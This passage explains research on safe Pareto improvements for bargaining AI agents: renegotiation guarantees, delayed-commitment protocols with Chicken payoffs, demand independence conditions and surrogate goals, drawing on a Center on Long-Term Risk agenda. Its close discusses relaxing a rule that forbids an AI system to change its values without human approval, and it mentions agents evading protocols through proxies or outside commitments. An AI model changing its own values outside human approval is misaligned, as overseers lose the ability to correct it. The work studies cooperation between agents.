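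Even then, the guarantee may be worth little. If Alice and Bob can divide $10 however they like, one efficient outcome gives everything to Alice and another gives everything to Bob. Each player's lowest efficient payoff is therefore zero, which is what they would get from disagreement anyway. The guarantee helps only when giving in completely is better than conflict, as it may well be when the alternative is war. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that the guarantee can't be strengthened in general. In any game where the players' interests partly conflict, some beliefs would lead them to do no better than this minimum, even if they renegotiated repeatedly.

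### Delaying when commitments take effect

Another proposal tries to prevent the clash instead of softening it. Agents make commitments through a shared system, such as a blockchain or a powerful international body, which records when each commitment is published. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay. Before the delay ends, the agent must send the system a sealed decision to keep or withdraw the commitment. Only the agent that committed later can make its decision depend on the other's.

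Suppose Alice and Bob are playing Chicken, where a crash is worth −100 to each, going straight while the other swerves is worth 10, and swerving is worth −20. Alice commits to going straight, and a second later Bob does the same before seeing her commitment. Without a delay, they would crash. With a one-minute delay, Bob has time to learn that Alice committed first, and he can send the decision "withdraw if Alice doesn't". Alice keeps her commitment, so Bob swerves.

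An additional rule lets them look for a better outcome. Alice can make her decision depend on a later offer from Bob, if he allows it. Bob might offer to stop, admit that Alice is braver and pay her 1 if she stops too. Alice would then get 11 instead of 10, and Bob would get −1 instead of −20.

The protocol favors whoever commits first, so it doesn't make the outcome fair. It also can't force Bob to give way. He could keep his commitment whatever Alice does, either in the hope that she will back down or to earn a reputation for ruthlessness. To stop agents from making their decisions credible too early, the protocol lets anyone who learns a sealed decision before the deadline cancel the commitment. An agent might get around this by having a trusted proxy submit its decision. The greatest difficulty is that agents could make binding commitments outside the system. An agent that expects to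 win a race has the most reason to do so, much as Clippy has reason to avoid descending lists.

### The problem of unchanged demands

The Center on Long-Term Risk published DiGiovanni's research agenda in April 2026. He thinks advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without any special effort, but he doesn't consider this certain enough to rely on. Much of the agenda is about how agents can be sure that making clashes less harmful won't lead to bolder demands, which is the problem that keeps Clippy from taking part.

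A fallback can have this effect in the $5-or-$8 game. Suppose an agent's counterparts either yield or insist on $5. If every clash ends with $2 each, demanding $8 earns more on average than demanding $5 when more than half of them yield. Without the fallback, more than 62.5% would have to yield. An agent that expects 55% to yield would therefore demand $8 with the fallback and $5 without it. But counterparts may also yield less often, because insisting on $5 against a demand for $8 now gets them the same $2 as yielding. Either side has a reason to hesitate, since it isn't obvious who would gain overall.

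DiGiovanni distinguishes two conditions that counterparts might impose. Under participation independence, an agent's demands are the same as if its counterpart had declined to take part. Under foreknowledge independence, they are the same as if the agent had known beforehand that its counterpart would decline. An agent that demands 60% whether or not its counterpart takes part meets the first condition. It violates the second if it would have demanded only 50% had it known there would be no fallback. If its counterpart then declines, the higher demand makes conflict more likely. Researchers haven't settled whether agents need to meet the second condition.

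According to the agenda, some of the assumptions behind the renegotiation results may also fail. Agents may not commit at the same time, and one that announces its commitment first may influence the other. An agent may look only at whether its counterpart uses safe Pareto improvements at all, and bargain harder against those that do. The published version of the set-based program also offers its fallback even to a counterpart that renegotiates more aggressively, so the counterpart loses little by doing so. DiGiovanni thinks making the offer conditional would fix this, but hasn't yet confirmed it formally. A more recent post listed on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page adds the worry that taking part or staying out could signal how aggressive an agent is.

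Surrogate goals might avoid the need to verify what an agent would have done in other circumstances. If an agent really cares about the surrogate and takes it into account in all its later bargaining decisions, counterparts need only check that its goals have changed. But this may work only if the agent adopts the surrogate goal before making any other commitments. An agent that chose its demands first would have chosen them without caring about the surrogate, and they might have been bolder as a result.

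Early decisions could therefore rule out safe Pareto improvements later. DiGiovanni gives the example of developers who adopt a seemingly prudent rule forbidding an AI system to change its values without human approval. If the system faced a conflict when it couldn't reach any humans, it would be unable to adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could allow an exception for that case. The agenda proposes testing whether current AI models recommend commitments that would rule out such options. The Center on Long-Term Risk has published a brief report on its first tests, but a shortage of researchers is holding back progress, according to its *Summer Update 2026*.
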